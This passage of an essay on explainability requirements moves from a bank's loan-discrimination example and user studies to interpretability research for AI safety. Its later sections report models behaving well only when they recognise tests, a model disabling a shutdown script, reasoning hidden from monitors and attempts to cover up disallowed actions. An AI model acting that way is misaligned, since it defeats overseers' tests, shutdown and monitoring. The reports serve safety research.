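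Few development teams seem to use any of these methods. In interviews with Mancine and colleagues, AI specialists connected with a Brazilian research centre said they handled explainability case by case, without structured documents for recording their decisions. The reason for choosing a counterfactual over an attribution may therefore exist only in the developer's memory.

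## One task under several goals: what the task description leaves out

Several people can also bring a developer the same task. In the links that Suresh and colleagues mention between their seven objectives and five tasks, every task serves at least two objectives. The hierarchy is therefore a graph but not a tree, because a node in a tree has at most one parent. "Detect discriminatory behaviour" has four parent objectives, including the loan officer's (deciding what to do with a score) and the refused applicant's (contesting a decision).

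### Two searches for discrimination

Suppose the bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and recommends approval at 90% or more. A 55-year-old applicant gets 87%. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The officer wants to know whether 87% is too low for someone of this age, so she compares predictions with outcomes. If 93% of past borrowers over 50 with an estimate of about 87% repaid, the model underrates such people by six points, and she has a reason to override it. If 89% repaid, the corrected estimate is still below the cut-off and the refusal stands. Her threshold for this application is therefore three points. A warning beside the score is enough evidence for her, because she makes the decision herself. (The comparison has a weakness. The bank lent to people below the cut-off only when an officer overrode the model, and those officers presumably picked the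 better risks.)

The applicant wants to know whether she was refused the loan because of her age. She needs to compare her application with a copy in which only the age differs. If the model gives the copy 91%, her age changed the decision, but if it gives the copy 89%, her age counted against her without changing the decision. She also has to convince someone else, such as the bank's complaints department or a court, so she needs a record of both results that they can check.

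The two searches can give opposite answers about the same model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the applicant, aged 55 | 87% | 87% |
| Actual repayment by borrowers over 50 with that estimate | 87% | 93% |
| Estimate for the same application at age 45 | 91% | 87% |
| Officer's search | Finds nothing | Finds that the model underrates older people |
| Applicant's search | Finds that age reversed the result | Finds nothing |

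Model A uses age, and its estimates are accurate because older borrowers in the bank's data repay less often. Model B ignores age but counts shorter working hours against applicants, although people over 50 who cut their hours usually repay. A developer who programmed only the officer's search would clear model A, one who programmed only the applicant's would clear model B, and both could truthfully report that they had carried out the task.

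Running every known comparison would not settle the matter, because a model can seldom pass them all. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a finding by Deck and colleagues that two common definitions of fairness are incompatible. *Equalised odds* requires the model to approve the same share of good payers in every group, and the same share of bad payers. *Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. Suppose 80 of 100 people in one group would repay and 50 of 100 in another, and the model approves 90% of good payers and 20% of bad payers in both:

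- First group: the model approves 72 good payers and 4 bad ones, so 95% of approved applicants repay.
- Second group: it approves 45 good payers and 10 bad ones, so 82% repay.

The model meets the first definition but not the second. A good payer has the same chance of approval in either group, but an officer should rely less on an approval in the second group. Someone has to choose which comparison matters, and that choice depends on who is asking and why.

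### Merging and splitting the task

If the analyst merges the two searches into one node, the developer gets the instruction to detect discriminatory behaviour and has to guess which search to program. The developer can then carry out the merged task in a way that satisfies one parent goal but not the other, whereas in the aircraft example the same leaves were enough for both the stopping goal and the flight safety goal.

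The analyst could instead give each objective its own version of the task. The published typology has 13 links between objectives and tasks, so its five tasks would become 13. Suresh and colleagues add that the kind of discrimination to look for, and the way to present it, may also depend on the field and on what the person knows. Allowing for two levels of knowledge and three kinds of loan would turn the 13 tasks into 78. Many would be nearly identical, and a developer who corrected a mistake in one would have to find and correct it in the others.

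### The parameter rule in i+

i+, an extension of the i* notation by Liaskos and colleagues, shows where a merged task loses its purpose. Goals and tasks in i+ have parameters, which stand for the people and things involved. By convention, the first parameter is the agent that pursues the goal or performs the task. When an analyst refines a goal without attaching a condition, the subgoal or task may use only the parent's parameters, and it may omit some of them.

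The bank's analyst could therefore refine

BiasExplained(b, s, x, u)

into

CheckBias(b, x)

where b is the explanation program, s the person who wants the explanation, x the application and u the purpose. Two different goals then lead to the same task:

- BiasExplained(program, officer, 204, rely on the score) leads to CheckBias(program, 204).
- BiasExplained(program, applicant, 204, contest the refusal) leads to CheckBias(program, 204).

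i+ identifies each instance of a task by the values of its parameters, so the two goals share a single instance. This has an odd consequence when the analyst runs the model. In the translation that Liaskos and colleagues use for simulation, a task counts as performed from the moment an agent performs it, and a goal counts as satisfied once the tasks that achieve it have been performed. If the program runs the officer's check on Monday, the applicant's goal also counts as satisfied on Monday, even if she has not asked for anything yet.

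Nobody can tell from the task alone which goal it was run for, either. If an auditor asks why the program ran the check, the axiom that explains a task by the goal it serves will return both goals. The bank could keep a log of requests to find out who had asked, but the answer would then come from the log rather than from the axiom.

Dropping a parameter is sometimes harmless. In the meeting example, the organizer's goal has no parameter for the initiator, but it still identifies the meeting. The recorded history includes the request to schedule that meeting, so a program can find the initiator there.

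The rule would equally allow the analyst to write CheckBias(b, s, x, u), which drops nothing and would give two separate instances. But if the parent has no parameter for purpose, the analyst can add one lower down only through a conditional refinement. Liaskos and colleagues use a conditional refinement to turn the goal of collecting everybody's timetables into one goal for each potential participant. The bank could similarly create one check for each purpose an applicant has, if somebody asks her and records the answer. Even then, "contest the refusal" is only a label until the analyst writes down which comparison, threshold and evidence go with it.

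### What definitions of an explanation record

Requirements engineers have proposed several definitions of an explanation, each with a fixed set of fields for the analyst to fill in. Leue and colleagues compare four of these definitions and then propose a fifth. The four come from Köhl and colleagues (2019); Chazette; Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*; and Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff (2024), in *Explainability Engineering Challenges*. All five include the explanandum and the recipient, but they differ in the other fields.

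| Definition | Separate aspect | Context | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bersani and colleagues | No | Only for an explainable system | No |
| Chazette | No | Yes | No |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | No | Only for an explainable system | Yes |
| Leue and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Leaving out the aspect loses little information, because the explanandum can itself be one aspect of a system, but leaving out the goal can lose more. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* mentions that people want to understand a system for different reasons, such as trusting it or fixing a bug, but its definition does not include the reason.

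Köhl and colleagues' fields distinguish the officer from the applicant, who belong to different groups and read their explanations in different circumstances. They do not distinguish between two refused applicants who receive the same letter, one of whom wants to contest the refusal while the other wants to reapply. A goal field can record that difference if the analyst fills it in carefully. Leue and colleagues' example goals for a smart coffee machine include the consumer's trust and fewer production delays. An analyst who wrote "trust" for both applicants would fill in the field without recording any difference between them.

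Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of the explanation from the context of the event it explains. In their example, a man fails to get a coffee from the machine and later learns from an app that it was being cleaned. The distinction matters to the refused applicant because the bank may have replaced its model since refusing her, and she needs the old one checked.

The table below fills in these fields for the two loan requirements and adds three more.

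| Field | Officer's requirement | Applicant's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | Loan officers | Refused applicants |
| Explanandum | The model's estimate for an application | The refusal of her application |
| Aspect | Accuracy for the applicant's age group | Effect of her age on the result |
| Context of the event | The application now under review | The model version and data on the day of the refusal |
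| Context of the explanation | Ten minutes, with the file open | A complaint to somebody outside the lending department |
| Goal | Decide whether to rely on the estimate | Contest the refusal |
| Comparison | Estimated and actual repayment in the same age group | Her application and a copy with a different age |
| Threshold | The correction would move the estimate across the cut-off | The change of age would reverse the result |
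| Evidence | A warning beside the estimate | A record of both results that others can check |

None of the five definitions has a field for the last three rows. Bersani and colleagues come closest, because their requirements include a minimum quality that the recipients choose. In their example, a nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average is high enough. But that score measures what the nurse thinks of the explanations, whereas the bank's threshold is how large a difference between age groups has to be before it matters.

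### How practitioners write these requirements

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, an interview study with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, found that they typically tailored explanations to particular stakeholders. They often mentioned the lack of a standard approach as an obstacle.

Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, observed what happens when people use standard requirements methods. Eight practitioners at Daimler Truck worked on explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature and thought aloud as they did so. They collected the requirements, wrote them down and then checked them, with different participants trying different techniques at each step:

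- Collecting: interviews, brainstorming or task analysis.
- Writing: structured sentences, use case diagrams or softgoal graphs.
- Checking: walkthroughs, structured feedback or comparison with regulations.

The participants disagreed from the start about what an explanation was. The two who used task analysis struggled to say where an explanation belonged in a workflow, which Habiba and colleagues describe as a weak link between goals and functions. The written requirements overlapped with others about fairness and transparency, and participants did not know how to make them measurable. Softgoal graphs helped with trade-offs but were hard to manage. At the checking step, participants often discussed the wording of a requirement rather than whether the explanation would help anybody make a decision. Habiba and colleagues trace part of this trouble to ambiguities from the first step.

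Between collecting and writing the requirements, the researchers and participants combined them all into one document and removed redundant ones. This is good practice, but it could merge two requirements that have similar wording and different purposes. The study does not report whether that happened. Its results are preliminary, and with only two or three people per technique, it cannot show which works best.

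Obaidi and colleagues based their drafting tool on a guideline for wording requirements. They collected desirable properties of requirements from eight core publications and interviews with three developers. Twenty practitioners then rated 21 of these properties and chose the five most important. Correctness was among the most frequent choices, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the final ten, along with suitability for the audience. They reasoned that nobody can judge either property from the text of a requirement without knowing the stakeholder's need and the context of use.

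That is a sensible limit for a writing guideline, but a requirement can then have all ten properties and still serve the wrong purpose. For instance, a complete requirement must state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, but it need not say why anyone wants that outcome. The bank's analyst could write, "When a loan officer opens an application, the program displays any difference of more than five percentage points in approval rates between age groups." This requirement is clear and testable, but the program would show neither the officer's comparison nor the applicant's.

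The guideline also requires writers to limit each requirement to one thing and to split any that has several goals. That would help if the text mentioned both the officer's and the applicant's goals. But "Detect discriminatory behaviour" mentions only one activity, so a writer has no reason to split it.

Passing on the original request might help, though the evidence is mixed. Obaidi and colleagues based their test requirements on complaints in app reviews, and 18 developers rated how useful the original review would be for implementing three of them. The ratings covered the whole scale, but neutral or mildly positive ones were more common than extreme ones. A user may describe an annoyance in a review without explaining what she was trying to do.

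### Attaching context to the links

Contextual goal models are a compromise between merging and splitting. The analyst keeps the shared node and attaches conditions to the links around it. Ali, Dalpiaz and Giorgini, in *A Goal-based Framework for Contextual Requirements Modeling and Analysis*, illustrate this with a museum guide on a handheld device. A visitor can learn about a work of art from a terminal, from the device or from a member of staff. The terminal is an option only if it is free, it is nearby and the visitor can use it. Analysts can attach such conditions to top-level goals, AND- and OR-refinements, links between goals and tasks, dependencies and softgoal contributions. This saves them from writing out every variant of the model separately.

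The bank's analyst could refine "detect discriminatory behaviour" into two conditional alternatives:

- If an officer is deciding an application, compare estimates with repayments in the applicant's age group.
- If a refused applicant is contesting the decision, compare her application with a copy at a different age.

Context can also change what counts as success. Guimarães, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Pragmatic Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, give the example of an emergency service that must normally locate a patient to within 500 metres in under two minutes. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the limits are 200 metres and 20 seconds, while for minor discomfort the service has four minutes. Each limit in their model has its own context and measure, so the bank could record both of its thresholds under one goal. In *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026), the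 weights of softgoals vary with context. The bank could then give more weight to quick reading when the officer is the reader, and to complete evidence when the applicant is.

This only works if the system can detect its context. The museum guide can infer a visitor's interest in a painting from how long he stands in front of it. The bank's program can detect that a loan officer has logged in, but not why an applicant has opened her refusal letter. The bank could ask her, or it could wait until she files a complaint, though she may need the evidence before then.

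### Can anyone reuse a task with its context?

A developer might object that a task that includes its full context is useful only once. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will write or test a separate explanation method for each. Researchers also need common tasks to compare methods. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* recommends breaking broad demands such as accountability into narrower tasks so that researchers can solve and benchmark them.

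Models with a lot of context are also hard for people to use. Guimarães and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether a system could achieve its goals in various contexts. They took up to 17 minutes, and their answers were about 28% reliable, while an algorithm answered correctly within milliseconds. Contexts can contradict one another, and Ali, Dalpiaz and Giorgini (2010) developed automated checks for inconsistent contexts and for conflicts that arise while a system runs.

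The objection is right about full context, but the bank does not need all of that context. Both searches for discrimination use the same model and the same records of age, and both compare the model's estimate for an application with something else. A developer can write the shared parts once and pass in the comparison, the threshold and the form of evidence as parameters.

To decide what else to include in the task description, the analyst can ask of each detail whether changing it could make an adequate result inadequate. Purpose passes this test, as models A and B show, but the branch where the officer works almost certainly does not. A loan officer and the manager who reviews her decisions could probably share one check, though someone who knows lending would have to confirm that. The bank needs at least two versions of "detect discriminatory behaviour", and perhaps four if the developer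 and the regulator need their own comparisons.

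## Does success at the task carry up to the goal? The experiments

Every link in a goal tree implies a prediction. If understanding the explanation serves the bank's goal of overriding wrong recommendations, then officers who understand more should also override more of them. Researchers can test this by measuring how well two or more designs meet each goal, and checking whether the design that does better on the lower goal also does better on the higher one. Several popular links fail this test, even though it is weaker than KAOS's completeness condition: passing it shows only that the subgoal helps, not that it is enough.

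### Predicting a model's answer and making a decision

A common way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people to predict what the model will decide. This is a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. It is inexpensive to run, each question has a right answer, and it seems to measure understanding. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such tasks carry over to real decisions.

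They simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. The AI was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw 24 photographs of meals, half with one kind of explanation and half with another. The first kind showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar. The second listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful participant might notice that it had mistaken beets for bacon.

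In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true answer and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw both.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
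| Decision task: people who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

From the proxy task alone, a designer would have concluded that people understood both kinds of explanation equally well, and might have chosen the similar plates because people trusted them more. The proxy results partly carried over, since both kinds led to about the same number of correct decisions overall. But they did not reveal the 15-point difference in how often people caught the AI's errors, and catching errors is what the bank wants from its loan officer. Trust was also misleading, because in the decision task people trusted the ingredient lists more, even though they caught fewer errors with them.

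The experiment supports a simpler link, from receiving an explanation to deciding correctly. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those without AI.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differed because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can judge a meal without it. In the loan officer's tree, studying the explanation was a separate assumption. The proxy task makes that assumption true by design, so it cannot show what happens when people don't study the explanation.

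A third study offers some support for this. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. But they were mostly graduate students, and the difference could have other causes.

The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The experiments compare only two kinds of explanation, on an everyday question, with paid online workers. They show that the link from prediction to decision can fail, but not how often it does.

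### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a real task, real data and three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review payments whose scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low. In the experiment, the analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the score too, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method, for models made of decision trees).

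The score alone reduced the analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51%, barely better than guessing, because half of the selected transactions were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen a sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the increases were under nine.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and retailer, but made it more like the analysts' job. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions in each condition. They also added two placebo "explanations", one listing random features and the other obviously irrelevant ones,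 such as the last two digits of an internet address.

Their most important change was to measure money as well as accuracy. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 counts as a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate purchase of $100 counts as a loss of $80, because the customer may pay another way. They then express the analysts' total losses as a percentage of what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right.

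| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 s |
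| Score and irrelevant features | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 s |

None of the explanations significantly reduced the losses or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the retailer's goal. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions. But if all purchases had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than analysts lost in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, although its differences from the other conditions could be due to chance.

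The analysts' opinions were no better as a guide. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations, with LIME the highest. They rated their information as much worse when the explanation was a placebo, so they could tell sensible explanations from placebos, but this did not improve their decisions.

The study had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order and may have learned to ignore the explanations by the end. They caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the drop could be chance or a real harm. The study therefore doesn't prove that explanations are useless to fraud analysts. But the apparent benefit in the earlier experiment disappeared in this one, and the study shows how much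 a conclusion about a link can depend on how researchers measure the parent goal.

What the experiments compare also matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system that gave predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. This result supports the link from the whole system to better judgement, but no condition gave the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

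Newer experiments fit these results. The 2026 nurse-scheduling study and the 2025 study with a hidden attention test both raised doubts about how people use explanations, although their findings don't address whether people decided correctly. The bank has little reason to assume a chart of feature weights will improve its officers' decisions, and would do better to run its own test.

### From a safety goal to reconstruction error

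Researchers who study the inside of large language models have a longer chain of goals. Many of them want to prevent serious harm from AI, and for several years a popular way of pursuing this goal was roughly as follows:

- Safety: prevent a model from doing harm, for example by detecting that it has a hidden aim.
- Understanding: know what the model computes internally, and why.
- Features: split the model's internal activity into parts that match concepts a person can recognise.
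- Reconstruction: rebuild that activity accurately from a few parts at a time.

The last two steps use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the first network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) by combining a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, stands for one concept. They measure the reconstruction error, the difference between the combination and the original activations.

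Reconstruction error is precise and a computer can calculate it automatically, so it became a standard way to compare designs. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) recommends its design because it offers a better trade-off between the error and the number of features in use. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave two main goals, neither of which mentioned a use for sparse autoencoders: scaling them to larger models and doing further basic science on them.

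### Testing the lower links

In a real language model, nobody can check whether an autoencoder with low reconstruction error has found the right features, because nobody has a list of the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore generated artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

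Real activations may differ from this artificial data in ways that matter. But the result is the kind of counterexample an analyst looks for when testing a refinement, because the subgoal is met fairly well while its parent goal is met poorly. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild most of an activation from the wrong parts.

*SAEBench* (2025) is a set of evaluations that measure more than reconstruction. Some test the features themselves, including one for feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. Others test uses of the features, such as making a model forget a subject or removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The researchers found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better performance in practice.

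Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a link higher up, from features to the practical task of detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than one built on raw activations, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

They trained their classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The jailbreaks in the test had not appeared in training. Other prompts looked harmful but were not, such as those that asked the model only to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

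| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Clearly worse than the raw activations on unfamiliar prompts |

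The last row suggests that the autoencoder leaves out some information about harmful intent. Reconstruction error measures how much is missing but not what, and even a small omission can matter for a task.

Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder is working properly and the probe succeeds by combining many concepts. They add that one bad result would not have changed their minds, but other groups had reported similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no way of adding autoencoders to ordinary classifiers that consistently improved them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

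Autoencoders did better at finding patterns that nobody was looking for. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, a difference that a classifier could have exploited. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find such patterns too. Smith and colleagues also see promise in a newer type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is much less prone to feature absorption because of a fairly small change in training. They recommend that researchers spend less effort on the trade-off between error and sparsity and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at useful tasks.

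Reconstruction is sometimes a reasonable target. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded the pair only for accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions also became more informative during training in all three models they studied. On a benchmark where automated investigators must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with these descriptions did better than the alternatives.

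The same kind of measure failed with one method and worked with another. One plausible reason is that the second model receives information about the activation only through a written description, and the model that writes the description is initialized as a copy of an ordinary language model. A list of features does not start from human language in this way. If this is right, the link from reconstruction to understanding depends on an assumption about the method, and evidence for one method does not transfer to another.

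### Choosing a task by its connection to the goal

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and think they would have learned faster by testing the autoencoders on tasks. They could not say what a lower error meant, or how low the error had to be before an autoencoder was useful.

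They propose that researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would bring them closer to safe AI, and then find a proxy task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. (In the food experiment, "proxy task" instead meant predicting the AI's answer.) A proxy task is good enough if success at it would make the researchers believe that they had made progress on the North Star. In effect, the researchers judge whether a refinement link is credible before they do the work.

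Their main example is a project at the AI company Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often the model behaved badly, and the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

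Researchers want to know how well future models will behave. To find out, they need to stop models from acting differently in tests, so they try to suppress this effect in a model they already have. They found the direction to subtract by comparing a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Subtracting a direction may have side effects, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to show that a change in behaviour comes only from the model's loss of awareness that it is being tested.

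This example concerns the upper links in the older chain. The researchers understood very little of what was happening in Sonnet 4.5 but still repaired an important safety test, so this goal did not require complete understanding. In KAOS terms, the safety goal has an OR-refinement with an alternative that does not require full understanding. That is a reason to prefer the less demanding alternative, but not evidence that full understanding would fail to make models safer.

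Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the reasoning the model had written before acting and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

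This alternative relies on the domain assumption that models write down the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives evidence that this assumption is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

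Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its old aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. The company already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

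Both teams had worked on the older programme for years, so their decisions to change it are some evidence. But these decisions are expert judgements about how to spend the next year or two. Nobody has run an experiment that compares two ways of doing interpretability research and measures how safe the resulting models are, so the highest link in the chain remains untested under either approach.

### Research whose value no present task measures

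Some researchers think this emphasis on near-term tasks is a mistake. One of them argues, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can seldom predict how a discovery will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world. A researcher who only takes on projects with a visible payoff within ten years would never begin such work.

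Nanda and his colleagues reply that this might be true. They think some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but disagree among themselves about how much. They are arguing about what one more researcher should do. They expect that the field already does too much basic research, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind. They also think people persist too long with unproductive ideas, so they recommend checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere.

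Cammarata's recent essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the critics an example. It questions an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and somebody has to untangle them. Much of the early evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

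If Cammarata is right, much of the work on reconstruction addressed a problem that networks mostly do not have. This kind of false domain assumption is hard to find by testing autoencoders on useful tasks, because a bad result could also mean that the autoencoder needs improvement. Cammarata found it by studying neurons directly for many months. But the essay offers only a working hypothesis, and readable neurons would not make a model safe unless reading them also helped to prevent harm, which someone would still have to show.

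The two sides are fairly close. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, including one about how a network works. In another of its examples, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it, which tests understanding directly. According to Nanda's team, Lindsey's team explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long to develop an idea before testing it.

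The possibility of unmeasured benefits is a good reason for a field to keep some basic research, but a weak reason to believe in any particular project, because people can claim such benefits as easily for a project that is making no progress as for one that is about to succeed.

### When improving a measure stops being evidence

Suppose the bank's developers must raise the officers' pass rate on the quiz about explanations from 60% to 95%. They could write clearer explanations or print the quiz answers in bold. Either would reach the target, but only clearer explanations would help officers catch errors. Someone who sees only the pass rate cannot tell which the developers did.

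This is information loss again, but here trying to improve the quiz results can cause it. At Warsaw, the assumption about turning wheels may have failed because of the weather, whereas the assumption that passing the quiz shows understanding fails because people are trying to raise the pass rate. Before anyone tried to raise it, the pass rate was reasonable evidence of understanding, since people usually passed by studying the explanation.

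The tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after an economist's remark that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0% stopped being good evidence of its behaviour once the model could recognise the tests. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out that the law applies equally to the tasks that Google DeepMind recommends. Nanda and his colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model openly considers lying. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully.

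An analyst can keep some of the lost information by attaching the evidence to each link in the goal model. For the links in this section, the entries might look like this:

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Predicting a model's answers → catching its errors | Failed in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues |
| Trust or confidence → better decisions | No support in the food or fraud experiments |
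| Seeing an explanation → better decisions | Supported for food; no significant benefit for fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues |
| Lower reconstruction error → correct features | Failed on artificial data in Korznikov and colleagues |
| Autoencoder features → detecting harmful prompts | Worse than a simple probe in Smith and colleagues |
| Written descriptions of activations → finding a model's faults | Supported on one benchmark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
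| Complete understanding of a model → safety | Untested |

Each entry should also list the designs the researchers compared, because a link that holds across those designs may fail for one that developers have tuned to the measure. For the same reason, whenever the bank adopts a design because of its quiz results, it should measure the parent goal again and hide that test's planted errors from the developers.

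Measuring the parent goal takes more time. The second fraud study had seven conditions of 500 transactions, which at about a minute each comes to around 60 hours of reviewing, while a program can calculate a reconstruction error in the background. The bank can reasonably use the quiz every week and the planted errors twice a year, provided it treats a rising pass rate between the planted-error tests as a reason to expect improvement, not as proof of it.
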